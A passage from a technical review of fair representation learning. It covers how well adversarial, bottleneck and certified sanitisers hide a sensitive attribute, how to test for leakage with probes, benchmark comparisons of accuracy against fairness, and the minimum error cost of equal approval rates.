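The proof uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. Relabelling every record with a different name doesn't change how uncertain we are about which record we will see, so H(Z) = H(X). For the same reason, H(Z,S) = H(X,S). Subtracting H(S) from both sides of the second equation gives H(Z|S) = H(X|S), and therefore

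$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z|S) = H(X) - H(X|S) = I(X;S)$$

The reasoning is sound for features with a finite number of possible values. AdapFair's group-blind map preserves information about S for the same reason.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem requires the layers to be one-to-one, and a one-to-one σ isn't enough to ensure this. For example, a layer with weights (1, 1) sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same value. So Cerrato and colleagues are wrong, in general, to state that two different records always get different codes even if the layer outputs fewer numbers than it receives. With a finite list of records, exact ties are rare, because almost any small change to the weights breaks them. But a layer that turns two continuous features into one number has to merge some records, whatever its weights.

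An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and the first feature is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The second feature is a test score that has nothing to do with the group, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, recorded to one decimal place. A sanitiser has learned to nearly ignore the first feature:

$$z = x_2 + 0.01\,x_1$$

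An applicant with a score of 1.3 gets z = 1.31 in group A and 1.29 in group B. The second decimal place identifies everyone's group, so Z carries a full bit about S, as the theorem requires. Yet a probe with a single cut-off is right only about 52% of the time, because one cut-off cannot isolate that digit.

Small changes remove most or all of the leak. Rounding z to one decimal place gives both applicants 1.3 and hides S completely. If the score could take any value instead of only multiples of 0.1, the map would no longer be one-to-one, and the best possible probe would be right only 50.4% of the time. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has about the same effect.

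The example also shows why training is difficult. The leak is 1 bit whether the weight on the first feature is 0.01 or 0.0001, and it drops to zero only when the weight is exactly zero. Cerrato and colleagues note that, for features with finitely many values, I(Z;S) changes in jumps like this, so its gradient gives no useful direction for training.

Computers also round numbers, so in standard double precision tanh returns exactly 1 for any input above about 19, and very large inputs become indistinguishable. Many networks instead use ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero and so easily merges records. Cerrato and colleagues repeated their test of the adversarial classifier with ReLU, and the probes' success barely changed as γ increased. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, so it can't explain that failure. Imperfect adversarial training could explain the failures with both tanh and ReLU,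 so the theorem is probably not the main reason these methods leak the sensitive attribute in practice.

### Probes on genes, voices and faces

Studies from 2026 found similar leaks in quite different data. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a mouse's age from gene activity while hiding its sex, the tissue, the laboratory platform and the study it came from. They updated the adversary five times for every two updates the encoder made against it. A logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered considerable information about the hidden attributes, even though the adversary's predictions had become less and less correlated with them during training. A heavier adversarial weight usually reduced recovery but didn't eliminate it.

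Logistic regression is much simpler than the neural network used as the adversary, so the adversary's architecture didn't prevent it from identifying the study. The adversary may have failed to keep up with the encoder during training. Some recovery is also unavoidable if, for example, different studies used mice of different ages, because features that predict age then help identify the study.

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied gradient reversal to voice embeddings from 11,209 people. The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of probe.

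| Adversarial weight | Gender, linear | Gender, neural | Accent, linear | Accent, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90% | 91% | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | 85% | 78% | 22% | 41% |
| 5 | 67% | 70% | 16% | 41% |

The neural probe predicted accents better from the debiased embeddings than from the originals, but someone who ran only the linear probe would conclude that the adversary had hidden them. For gender at a weight of 1, the linear probe did better than the neural one, so neither kind of probe is always stronger.

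Plain accuracy is hard to interpret here because about 80% of the speakers are men. A probe with 67% accuracy does worse than always guessing "man", but it could still detect gender well above chance if it is right for 67% of men and 67% of women. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, would be 67%, compared with 50% for always guessing "man". Olijslager and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy, so their gender results don't show how much information remains.

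Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) tried a stronger attack in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. Their system compresses a photograph for transmission over a noisy channel. It combines an information bottleneck with adversarial training and LEACE, which it refits every five passes through the data. On CelebA, with smiling as Y and gender as S, a standard neural probe identified gender correctly 54.8% of the time. Guessing gender from the true smiling label alone would be right 58.0% of the time. Gender was much easier to recover from an encoder trained with gradient reversal (70.6%) than from one with no protection (56.9%).

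They then tested three trained copies of each system against an adaptive attacker, a larger probe trained for ten times as long with the best of four learning rates. It recovered the sensitive attribute with 53.5% accuracy on their system and 57.2% on the unprotected one. On FairFace, a collection of faces with seven race categories, its accuracy was between 15.3% and 16.0% on all four systems, including the unprotected one. Predicting race from the label alone would be 18.9% accurate.

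These scores can't be the best possible. Another attacker guessed gender with 57.4% accuracy from only the system's predictions of whether people were smiling. The system computes those predictions from the protected features, so an attacker who has the features should be able to do at least as well. On FairFace, too, the attacker with only the predictions did better than the one with the features. Eid and colleagues acknowledge a likely cause: the adaptive attacker chose its learning rate by accuracy on its own training data and could overfit, so more training alone doesn't make a probe strong. A different, deeper probe reached 57.8% on CelebA.

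### How to test for leakage

These results suggest a reasonably sound procedure:

1. Divide the data by person before cleaning. Train the sanitiser on one part, fit the probes on a second, choose their settings on a third and score them once on a fourth.
2. Rescale each number in Z, then try several families of probe, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks. Tune each of them.
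3. Report balanced accuracy or AUC, so that guessing scores 50% however unequal the groups are.
4. Run the same probes on the original features, on Z with the values of S shuffled, and on the classifier's predictions alone.
5. Train the sanitiser several times from different random starting points and report the spread.

Testing on new records matters because a sanitiser can hide S in the records it trained on and still leak it in others. If the data contain several records per person, the split should also be by person. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so a random split puts the same people in both the training and test sets. Eid and colleagues retrained with no people shared between the sets and found little change.

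The comparisons in step 4 reveal different mistakes. In one of Eid and colleagues' speech tests, S was an arbitrary grouping of speaker numbers. Probes couldn't predict it even from unprotected features, so a low score after cleaning didn't show that the cleaning had worked. If a probe on Z does worse than one on the predictions, the probe on Z needs improvement.

Sample size limits how precisely any probe can measure leakage of the sensitive attribute. With 500 test subjects in each group, a balanced accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, which corresponds to 6 points of parity gap. Cerrato and colleagues recommend testing on data whose distribution is known, such as particle-physics measurements, so that researchers can check a probe's result against the truth.

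### Why some codes cannot be certified

Even a careful probe gives only a lower bound on leakage. An upper bound that holds for every later classifier is harder to obtain, because the cleaned features Z may have too many possible values. Suppose Z takes a million equally likely values, and each value belongs entirely to one group or the other with no pattern. An auditor with 30,000 records will not have seen about 97% of the values, and can only guess the group of a new person with one of those. The auditor would find a parity gap of about 0.03, while someone who knew which group every value belonged to could build a classifier with a gap of 1.

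Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) prove in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* that for any one-to-one encoder of continuous features, some population exists in which the true worst-case gap is 1 but every auditor with a finite sample finds a gap of zero. An estimate can be reliable for every population only if the encoder limits how much Z reveals about X, as measured by chi-squared mutual information. Limiting ordinary mutual information is not enough, because it can be small even when the number of possible codes is infinite.

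### Adding Gaussian noise

Their solution is to add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every code. Neighbouring codes then overlap, so a sample contains information about values it doesn't include. Let r be the length of the longest possible code before noise, divided by σ, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of people sampled from each group. The auditor's average error in estimating the worst-case gap is then at most

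$$2\,e^{r^2/2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_B}}\right)$$

With 10,000 people in each group and r = 1, the average error is at most 0.066. With r = 3, the formula gives a bound of 3.6, which is uninformative because a gap can't exceed 1.

This guarantee covers every later classifier and every population, but only on average over possible samples. *FARE* is slightly too harsh in objecting that an average gives no assurance about the sample a data producer actually has. Because the error is never negative, it is at most ten times its average with at least 90% probability, although in the example with r = 1 this allows an error of up to 0.66.

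Gitiaux and Rangwala compared an auditor's estimate with the gap that a new neural network reached on the same codes. They ran two tests, one with points on two spiral surfaces and one with simple drawn shapes.

| Data | Sanitiser | Auditor's estimate | New network's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | Adversarial | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Spirals | Noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes | Adversarial | 0.02 | 0.54 |
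| Shapes | Noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Adding noise brought the estimates much closer to what the new network achieved, though the network still exceeded them. On the spirals, noise also greatly increased the reconstruction error. On Adult, with enough noise, the auditor's estimate was above the gaps that later networks reached. But the test of accuracy on Adult used σ = 0.015. At that level the formula is informative only if every code lies within about 0.04 of the origin, so the support for that sanitiser is mostly experimental.

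### Flows with known densities

Fair normalising flows (Balunović et al.) use a separate invertible network for each group. The one-to-one theorem doesn't prevent them from hiding S, because two people from different groups can receive the same code.

When the encoder is invertible, a designer who knows how common each record is in each group can compute the best possible probe. A standard formula gives how common each code is in each group, which is enough to determine that probe. The designer can draw samples to measure the probe's success. Estimating the total variation distance to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 samples per group.

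The method is even simpler for categorical data. Suppose three types of record make up 50%, 30% and 20% of group A, and 20%, 50% and 30% of group B. If the most common type in each group gets one code, the second most common another, and the least common a third, the codes have the same distribution in both groups. This may also pair people whose likely outcomes are very different, so Balunović and colleagues can match records separately within each predicted outcome, which makes the result somewhat less fair.

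They compared their method on Adult, using sex as S, with three adversarial methods: one by Madras and colleagues, one by Roy and Boddeti, and Adversarial Forgetting.

| Sanitiser | Income accuracy | Probe like the training adversary | Stronger attack | Computed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Roy and Boddeti | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
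| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| Fair normalising flows | 84.4% | Not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

The stronger attack used a larger network against the method of Madras and colleagues, and a simple preprocessing step against the other two adversarial methods. A maximum accuracy of 61.1% in recovering the sensitive attribute limits any classifier's parity gap to about 22 points.

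That maximum is valid only if the designer correctly estimates how common each record is in each group. If the estimate for each group is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation distance, the limit on the distance between the groups' codes grows by at most ε. But the designer usually can't calculate ε for real data. In the experiments, probes trained on real records stayed at or near the computed limits, which is encouraging, but a better probe might recover more.

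### A finite number of codes

*FARE* avoids estimating densities by sorting people into a limited number of cells. A decision tree makes the cells, choosing splits that separate the outcomes but keep the groups mixed, and everyone in a cell gets the same code. The certificate then comes from counting:

1. Use the training data to limit how large each group's share of the population could be.
2. Use a second set of people to limit how large each group's share of each cell could be.
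3. Use a third set to limit the average of these results over the whole population.

The steps' small chances of error add up to 5%, so with 95% confidence, no classifier that uses only the codes has a parity gap above the certificate. This holds for any shape of data and any type of classifier, provided that new people come from the same population as the sample and that the designer fixed the sanitiser before looking at the people used in steps 2 and 3. Someone who certifies fifty sanitisers and publishes the best result can't claim 95% confidence for it.

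The certificate depends heavily on the number of people per cell. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each of 20 cells contains 50 people from each group. If we allow a 0.1% chance of error in each direction for each cell, either group's true share of a cell could be as high as about 65%. The certificate would then be about 0.30, even though the sample shows no difference between the groups. With 10,000 people per cell, it would be about 0.03.

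On a set of health insurance records, a classifier trained on one sanitiser's codes had 79.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points, while the certificate was 39.1 points. *FARE* reports 24 more classifiers trained on the same codes, half of them deliberately unfair, and all had parity gaps below the certificate. The certificates can be much looser when the codes are used for other tasks. Across five new tasks, classifiers with measured gaps of at most 5 points had certificates from 12 to 57 points.

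Each code consists of the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature in its cell. A frozen classifier could therefore take these codes as input, although it could make only as many different decisions as there are cells. *FARE* tested only newly trained classifiers.

### Choosing the limit in advance

With *FARE*, the designer learns the limit only after training, whereas the October 2025 method of Luo and colleagues lets the user choose a maximum parity gap ε and an acceptable chance of failure δ beforehand. The method trains a sanitiser on 90% of the training data, then trains a separate adversary on the same people's codes. It uses the remaining 10% to compute a confidence interval for the adversary's parity gap, and returns the sanitiser if the interval stays within ε. Otherwise it returns no solution, and it doesn't try again with the same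 test data because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

The method guarantees a probability of at most δ that the sanitiser it returns breaks the limit. This assumes that all the data come independently from one population, that the sample is large enough for a standard t-test, and that the adversary is the best possible one. The last assumption is the weak point, because in practice the method has only a trained approximation of that adversary. If the trained adversary finds a gap of 0.05 when a better one would find 0.30, the test gives high confidence in an estimate that is too low. The guarantee therefore depends on the strength of the trained adversary, just as an ordinary probe test depends on the strength of its probe.

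Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times per setting on Adult, health records and census data, with δ = 0.1. Their method and *FARE* kept failures at or below 10%, including when the later task was to predict S itself. Several other methods failed more often, even after passing on validation data. *FARE*'s certificates were often several times larger than ε, and predictions from its codes tended to be less accurate when ε was small. Twenty runs can't confirm that a failure rate is at most 10%, because even zero failures would be consistent with a true rate of about 14%.

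A bank that uses one fixed classifier and doesn't share the cleaned features Z doesn't need any of these guarantees, because it can measure the classifier's parity gap directly. Testing 1,000 new applicants from each group is enough to estimate the gap to within about 4 points.

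## Which methods keep the most accuracy at a given level of fairness?

No method keeps the most accuracy in every case. When someone can refit the classifier, the better bottleneck methods and some newer methods without adversaries have done better than adversarial ones in published tests, but the ranking changes with the task and with the size of the fairness gap the user will accept. Few studies directly compare bottleneck and adversarial methods on a frozen classifier.

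### Comparing whole curves

Most sanitisers have a weight that sets how strongly training favours fairness over accuracy. To compare sanitisers properly, researchers need to try many values of this weight, measure accuracy and the gap on new people each time, and compare the resulting curves. This can take a lot of computing. On Adult, Gupta and colleagues needed 6,000 passes through the data to train models from scratch at 30 settings. Starting from one trained model and changing the weight in small steps took 780 passes and gave an equally good curve.

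In this invented example, the unmodified classifier has 85% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.20. Rejecting everyone would give 75% accuracy.

| Largest gap allowed | Sanitiser P | Sanitiser Q | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 84.5% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 77.0% | 81.5% | 77.5% |

P ranks above Q in the first row but below it in the last, so if a paper reported only one of these rows, its ranking would depend on which one it chose. A user who must meet a particular limit should compare the methods at that limit.

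Random rejection involves no sanitiser. It keeps the unmodified classifier's decision with probability q and otherwise rejects the applicant. If the unmodified classifier has accuracy A and gap G, and the constant decision has accuracy C, then

$$\text{gap} = qG, \qquad \text{accuracy} = qA + (1-q)C$$

No lender should reject people at random, but a sanitiser that does worse than random rejection isn't worth using, and P does worse at a gap of 0.05. Flipping decisions at random, another trivial baseline, gives the same formula with C = 50%, so it is never better than mixing in the best constant decision.

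Researchers rarely compare their methods with a random baseline. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, counted 308 experiments, of which 254 compared the method with an unmodified model and 13 used a random baseline. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) describes Fairea, a tool that automatically draws the baseline from increasingly randomised versions of the original model. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) used Fairea and found that existing methods made both accuracy and fairness worse in 6.4% to 29.2% of cases, depending on the method.

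The unmodified classifier also needs careful tuning, because almost any method will look good next to a poorly tuned one. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers seven datasets, well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat specialised fairness methods. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique not designed for fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets.

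Mixing two settings of a sanitiser can improve its curve too. Suppose one setting gives 80% accuracy with a gap of 0.05 and another gives 84% with a gap of 0.15. Choosing between them by coin toss for each person gives 82% accuracy and a gap of at most 0.10. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proved a version of this for equalised odds, with accuracy and unfairness both measured as information. If predictors may be random, the best possible curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and mixing two predictors can get as close as desired to any point on it. A dip in a published curve is therefore a weakness of the trained models, not something fairness requires.

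Some methods have no adjustable fairness weight. Tayebi and colleagues present this as an advantage of their contrastive method, in which the mix of pairs in the data determines the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But a user who needs a smaller fairness gap has no obvious way to reduce it.

### The 2021 benchmark

Gupta and colleagues compared both families on Adult, with sex as S, and on Heritage Health, a dataset of about 51,000 patients with nine age groups as S. The health task was to predict an index related to ten-year survival. Every method produced codes of eight numbers. For each setting, Gupta and colleagues rescaled the codes, refitted a small neural network five times, and recorded its average accuracy and largest parity gap. The table gives the scores introduced earlier, where 1 is the maximum.

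| Method | Family | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Bottleneck | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| Song and colleagues | Bottleneck and adversarial | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | Bottleneck | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| Madras and colleagues | Adversarial | 0.155 | Two groups only |
| Roy and Boddeti | Adversarial | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Adversarial | 0.087 | 0.156 |

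Every method with a bottleneck scored higher than every purely adversarial one. Some adversarial codes led to larger gaps than a network trained on the original features with no fairness method. But the type of method explains only part of the difference in scores. On Adult, the two pure bottleneck methods differ by 0.125, while the weaker one beats the best adversarial method by only 0.027.

In the paper's own tests, much of its method's advantage came from rewarding only the information about Y that S does not already supply and from replacing the decoder with a matching task, both described earlier.

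A single score per method also doesn't show when the ranking of methods changes with the size of the fairness gap. On Adult, Song and colleagues' method was competitive at small gaps but could not reach the higher accuracy that larger gaps allow, because its upper limit on leakage also restricts useful information.

The group that developed the winning method also ran this benchmark. Cerrato and colleagues later found that most methods led to about equally fair and accurate decisions, so the bottleneck advantage may be smaller than it appears from these scores.

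### Matching the groups without an adversary

A newer method does without both the adversary and the decoder. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, push each group's codes towards the same standard normal distribution. If every group reaches it, the codes are independent of S. To measure the remaining distance, they use characteristic functions. A distribution's characteristic function is the average of $e^{i\,t\cdot z}$ for every possible t, and two different distributions never have the same one. The penalty is

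$$\sum_s \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\,e^{-\|t_j\|^2/2} - \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i:\,s_i=s} e^{i\,t_j\cdot z_i}\right|^2$$

where $n_s$ is the number of people from group s in the batch. (The i in the exponent of the second term is the imaginary unit, and elsewhere i numbers the people.) The first term inside the bars is the characteristic function of the standard normal, and the second is the group's average at a randomly chosen test point $t_j$.

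This penalty detects differences that a weak adversary misses. In the earlier example, group A's codes are near −1 and 1 and group B's are near 0, so a linear adversary can't separate the groups. But at t = 1, the groups' averages are about 0.54 and 1, so the penalty pushes the codes to change.

A simpler version matches only the means and variances of the groups. It can guarantee that a logistic regression probe will recover little information about S, but the guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Neither version needs S at decision time.

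Sinigaglia and colleagues compared their codes with both older families of methods on the version of Adult that Moyer and colleagues had used. In that version, always guessing the larger group identifies sex correctly 67.5% of the time.

| Method | Family | Income accuracy | Probe accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic functions | Matching | 85.0% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance only | Matching | 85.0% | 67.9% |
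| Moyer and colleagues | Bottleneck | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | Bottleneck | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| An earlier adversarial method | Adversarial | 83.1% | 88.8% |

The probe results look nearly perfect, partly because plain accuracy understates leakage when one group is larger. In another test on Adult, where guessing scored 50%, a deep network predicted sex from the main version's codes with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier using these codes could therefore have a parity gap of about 13 points or more. Fair normalising flows leaked slightly more in that test and were slightly less accurate on income. Adversarial methods were up to 1.1 points more accurate on income than the new codes but leaked far more.

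These tests measure accuracy at a given level of leakage, not at a given parity gap. They also don't show how a frozen classifier would perform, because the classifier was trained together with the encoder.

The method worked best with codes of only one to three numbers. A one-number code that predicts income well is nearly the classifier's score itself, and may be of little use for any other task.

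### Changing the task changes the ranking

Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that testing on a single task rewards this kind of narrow code. In their benchmark, TransFair, they train each sanitiser with one label, then refit a small neural network on the codes to predict that label and four others.

The first dataset covers 183,896 working Californians, with sex as S and an income above $50,000 as the training label. The second contains 218,415 records of hospital stays, with age over 60 as S. Pouget and colleagues chose new labels that differ in how closely they match the training label. The earnings label matches the income label for 86% of people, while the label for weeks worked matches it for only 55%. Unrelated labels would match for 50%.

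TransFair tests five methods. Two are bottleneck methods, one by Moyer and colleagues and one by Gupta and colleagues. The others are FARE, fair normalising flows and sIPM-LFR, a relative of adversarial training that penalises a measured distance between the groups' codes. TransFair includes no ordinary adversarial method, so it can't show whether bottleneck or adversarial methods keep more accuracy at a given level of fairness.

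All five methods did reasonably well on labels close to the training label and much worse on the others. On the health data, some cleaned features led to larger parity gaps than the original features when the new label was weakly related to the training label.

For example, suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a positive new label, and one original column matches that label exactly. A classifier using this column makes no errors and has a gap of 20 points. A sanitiser trained for another task drops the column and keeps one that equals 1 for 70% of group A and 30% of group B, with no other connection to the new label. The most accurate classifier now predicts positive whenever the kept column is 1. It is right only 54% of the time, and its gap is 40 points.

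*FARE* seemed best on the labels used for training, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on several new ones, such as commuting time. The new labels were not too hard to predict fairly, since *FARE* reached a reasonable trade-off when Pouget and colleagues trained it directly on each one.

A version of *FARE* trained to preserve the original features, instead of predicting the label, did better on labels weakly related to that one and worse on closely related ones. It sometimes used thousands of cells, and *FARE* generally can't compute its certificate above 200. A sanitiser that keeps enough detail for many tasks may therefore lose its guarantee.

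### Approaching a gap of zero

Xu's experiments focus on equalised odds and what happens as the gap approaches zero. Xu trained classifiers on Adult, COMPAS, a bank's marketing records, CelebA and US census data, using the same neural network design for the competing neural methods. The baselines include an adversarial method, as well as FR-Train and InfoFair, which estimate information with auxiliary models. Every method trained a new classifier, so the results compare training objectives and are only indirect evidence about sanitisers.

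Xu's own method estimates the remaining dependence directly from the data:

$$\hat I(\hat Y;S \mid Y) = \sum_y \hat P(y)\sum_s \hat P(s \mid y)\; D\big(\hat P(\hat Y \mid y,s)\,\|\,\hat P(\hat Y \mid y)\big)$$

For each true label, it compares each group's average prediction with the overall average. In the opening loan example, the result is about 0.017 nats. The estimate needs no second model. When it is based on counts, it tends to be too high, by about 0.002 nats for a batch of 500 people with two groups and two labels, whereas an adversary tends to underestimate.

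As fairness increased, predictions got worse at different rates on different datasets. On Adult and COMPAS, they declined gradually. On the bank data, they stayed almost as informative until the dependence was close to zero, and then got worse steeply. A result at a moderate gap on the bank data would therefore be a poor guide to how much worse predictions would get if the gap were closed completely.

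The ranking of the methods also depended on the gap. On COMPAS, the adversarial method and FR-Train matched or slightly beat Xu's method at moderate levels of dependence. As dependence approached zero, they became unstable, and increasing the fairness weight could make their predictions less informative without making them fairer. On Adult, Xu's method was narrowly best when judged on yes-or-no decisions, but another method, FairDRO, was narrowly best on predicted probabilities.

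Yes-or-no decisions can also hide differences in the underlying scores, as in the earlier example where raising the cut-off opened a gap. On CelebA, several methods looked about as fair as Xu's once a cut-off was applied, even though their predicted probabilities still depended on gender. Comparing probabilities is more relevant for a bank that may move its cut-off.

### What happens with a fixed classifier

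*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods, including the image perturbation and the triggers described earlier for deployed models, on the same network design. Each experiment was repeated ten times. The table shows the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps for six of the methods.

| Method | Classifier | CelebA, gender | UTKFace, age | UTKFace, race | CIFAR-10S, colour |
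|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Retrained | 0.048 | 0.256 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| FLAC | Retrained | 0.160 | 0.269 | 0.041 | 0.120 |
| Adversarial training | Retrained | 0.495 | 0.863 | 0.234 | 0.282 |
| Image perturbation | Fixed | 0.524 | 0.734 | 0.166 | 0.082 |
| Border trigger | Fixed | 0.576 | 0.811 | 0.179 | 0.249 |
| Patch trigger | Fixed | 0.559 | 0.806 | 0.150 | 0.250 |

UTKFace contains photographs of faces, and CIFAR-10S contains pictures of objects, some in colour and some in grey. Undersampling drops training images until every combination of group and label is equally common. FLAC trains a classifier whose features share little information with S, so it is the closest of the 13 methods to the bottleneck family.

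Undersampling beat every fixed-classifier method on all four tests, so anyone who can retrain the classifier should probably try it first. However, the image perturbation, which keeps the classifier fixed, had smaller gaps than the retrained adversarial classifier on three of the four tests.

The fixed-classifier methods did much worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than in their inventors' experiments. On CelebA's hair-colour task, Wang, Dong and colleagues reported that the perturbation reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.530 to 0.101, but Yang and colleagues measured 0.524 after cleaning. The networks and measures may differ, but this suggests the perturbation achieved little in their test. They don't list gaps for the unmodified network, which would have settled the question. They also ran each method at one chosen setting, so the results are single points and not curves.

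Both triggers also brought accuracy below 70% on CIFAR-10S. On CelebA, the perturbation's balanced accuracy, which weights both hair-colour classes equally, was much lower than its plain accuracy.

Keeping the classifier fixed doesn't always save computing time. On CelebA, training the perturbation took about four hours, while retraining the classifier with an adversary took 40 minutes. On CIFAR-10S, training the perturbation took 12 minutes and retraining the classifier took four hours.

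All three fixed-classifier methods in this study use adversarial training. No comparison described so far tests a bottleneck sanitiser and an adversarial one with the same frozen classifier. The random-rejection formula at least shows whether each published result beats a trivial alternative. In the next table, the constant decision is right 75% of the time on Adult and about 83% for hair colour on CelebA. The table gives parity gaps for GANSan (the record sanitiser of Aïvodji and colleagues) and equalised-odds gaps for the image methods.

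| Cleaning and frozen classifier | Gap before and after | Accuracy after cleaning | Trivial baseline at the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSan, gradient boosting | 0.171 → 0.035 | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| GANSan, neural network | 0.194 → 0.025 | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| GANSan, support vector machine | 0.371 → 0.051 | 66.1% | 75.4% |
| Image perturbation, hair colour | 0.530 → 0.101 | 94.5% | About 85% |
| Border trigger, hair colour | 0.231 → 0.167 | 95.1% | About 92% |
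| Patch trigger, hair colour | 0.231 → 0.121 | 89.0% | About 90% |

The perturbation is far above the baseline in the paper that introduced it. GANSan is well above the baseline with gradient boosting, although it had the unfair advantage of access to the true label. With the support vector machine, rejecting everyone would be both fairer and more accurate than using GANSan's sanitised records. The patch trigger roughly halves the fairness gap, but random mixing would be about as accurate at the same gap.

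### The families side by side

The accuracy figures below come from different datasets, so they can't be ranked against each other. A dash means the studies discussed so far do not support an entry.

| Family | Access needed | S needed at use | Accuracy cost | Residual dependence | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck codes | A classifier that can be refitted | Only in some methods | Scores of 0.18–0.31 on Adult in the 2021 benchmark | Sex predicted with 77.6% accuracy from Moyer and colleagues' codes, against 67.5% by guessing | An upper limit in theory, often lost in training |
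| Adversarial codes | A classifier that can be refitted | Usually no | Scores of 0.09–0.16 on Adult in the 2021 benchmark | Strong probes recover sex with 74.5–85.2% accuracy on Adult | None against stronger probes |
| Matching by characteristic functions | A classifier trained with the encoder | No | — | A deep probe recovers sex with 56.6% accuracy on Adult | Linear probes only, in the simpler version |
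| Codes with a tested limit | A classifier that can be refitted | No for *FARE*, yes for Luo and colleagues | — | *FARE*: at most a 39-point parity gap in one health test | High confidence for any classifier; Luo and colleagues also assume the best possible adversary |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | Embeddings, usually with a refitted head | No | AUC loss of 0.18 for a linear classifier and 0.02 for a neural one on chest X-rays | Neural probes reach an AUC of 0.86–0.90 on CelebA | Exact against linear probes on the fitting data |
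| GANSan records | None | Yes, and the true label | 3–12 points on Adult | 52–53% balanced accuracy for sex | None |
| Counterfactual distribution | Predictions of the frozen classifier | Yes | AUC loss of 0.005–0.137 on Adult and COMPAS | — | — |
| Image perturbation | Gradients and internal features | No | 1–3 points in the inventors' CelebA tests | — | None |
| Constant trigger | Gradients, or many queries | No | 1–7 points on CelebA | A text trigger leaves the original text intact | Only if evidence about S and Y is separate |
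| AdapFair | Scores and gradients | Optional | 0–9 points on skin images | Unchanged in the group-blind version | — |

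## What does cleaning cost, and when does it create new bias?

Some of the accuracy that sanitisers lose is unavoidable. When two groups have different base rates, every classifier that approves them at the same rate makes mistakes. Many sanitisers lose much more accuracy than this requires, and some remove one fairness gap but create a new one in the process.

### The minimum cost of equal approval rates

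Suppose a share π of a group would repay and the bank approves a share r of the group. Wrong approvals raise r above π and wrong rejections lower it, so the two shares differ by the wrong approvals minus the wrong rejections. The group's error rate e is the sum of the same two numbers, so it is at least as large as the difference:

$$|r-\pi| \le e$$

We can get from group A's base rate to group B's by way of the two approval rates. The direct distance can't be longer than this route:

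$$|\pi_A-\pi_B| \;\le\; |\pi_A-r_A| + |r_A-r_B| + |r_B-\pi_B| \;\le\; e_A + \text{parity gap} + e_B$$

and therefore

$$e_A + e_B \;\ge\; |\pi_A-\pi_B| - \text{parity gap}$$

If the parity gap is zero, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group's error rate is at least half that difference. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves this, and Parikh and colleagues credit the result partly to *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019).

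In the example of a lender with one yes-or-no feature, the base rates are 70% and 30%. The group-aware sanitiser causes a wrong decision for 20% of each group, so the two error rates add up to 0.4, the minimum possible. Random flipping leaves a parity gap of 0.2, which lowers the minimum to 0.2, but its error rates add up to 0.5.

The limit concerns decisions, so it also applies to a bank that sets a separate cut-off for each group. It doesn't account for group sizes. Suppose group B makes up 5% of the lender's applicants. The lender could keep its decisions for group A unchanged and approve four in seven of group B's defaulters, which would raise group B's approval rate to 70%, the same as group A's. Group B's error rate would be 40%, but overall accuracy would be 98%, the highest possible with equal approval rates. Training for overall accuracy therefore tends to concentrate mistakes in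 the smaller group.

Hiding S completely can remove more useful information than equal approval rates require. McNamara and colleagues argue that cleaning data is beneficial because it restricts users who would discriminate, but has drawbacks because it restricts all other users in the same way.

### When both groups end up worse off

*Inherent Tradeoffs* tested how adversarial training affects error rates on the Adult dataset, where 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. The paper reports the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them, and the group figures below are calculated from those.

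| Adversarial weight | Parity gap | Error, men | Error, women | Error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 19.5% | 8.0% | 15.7% |
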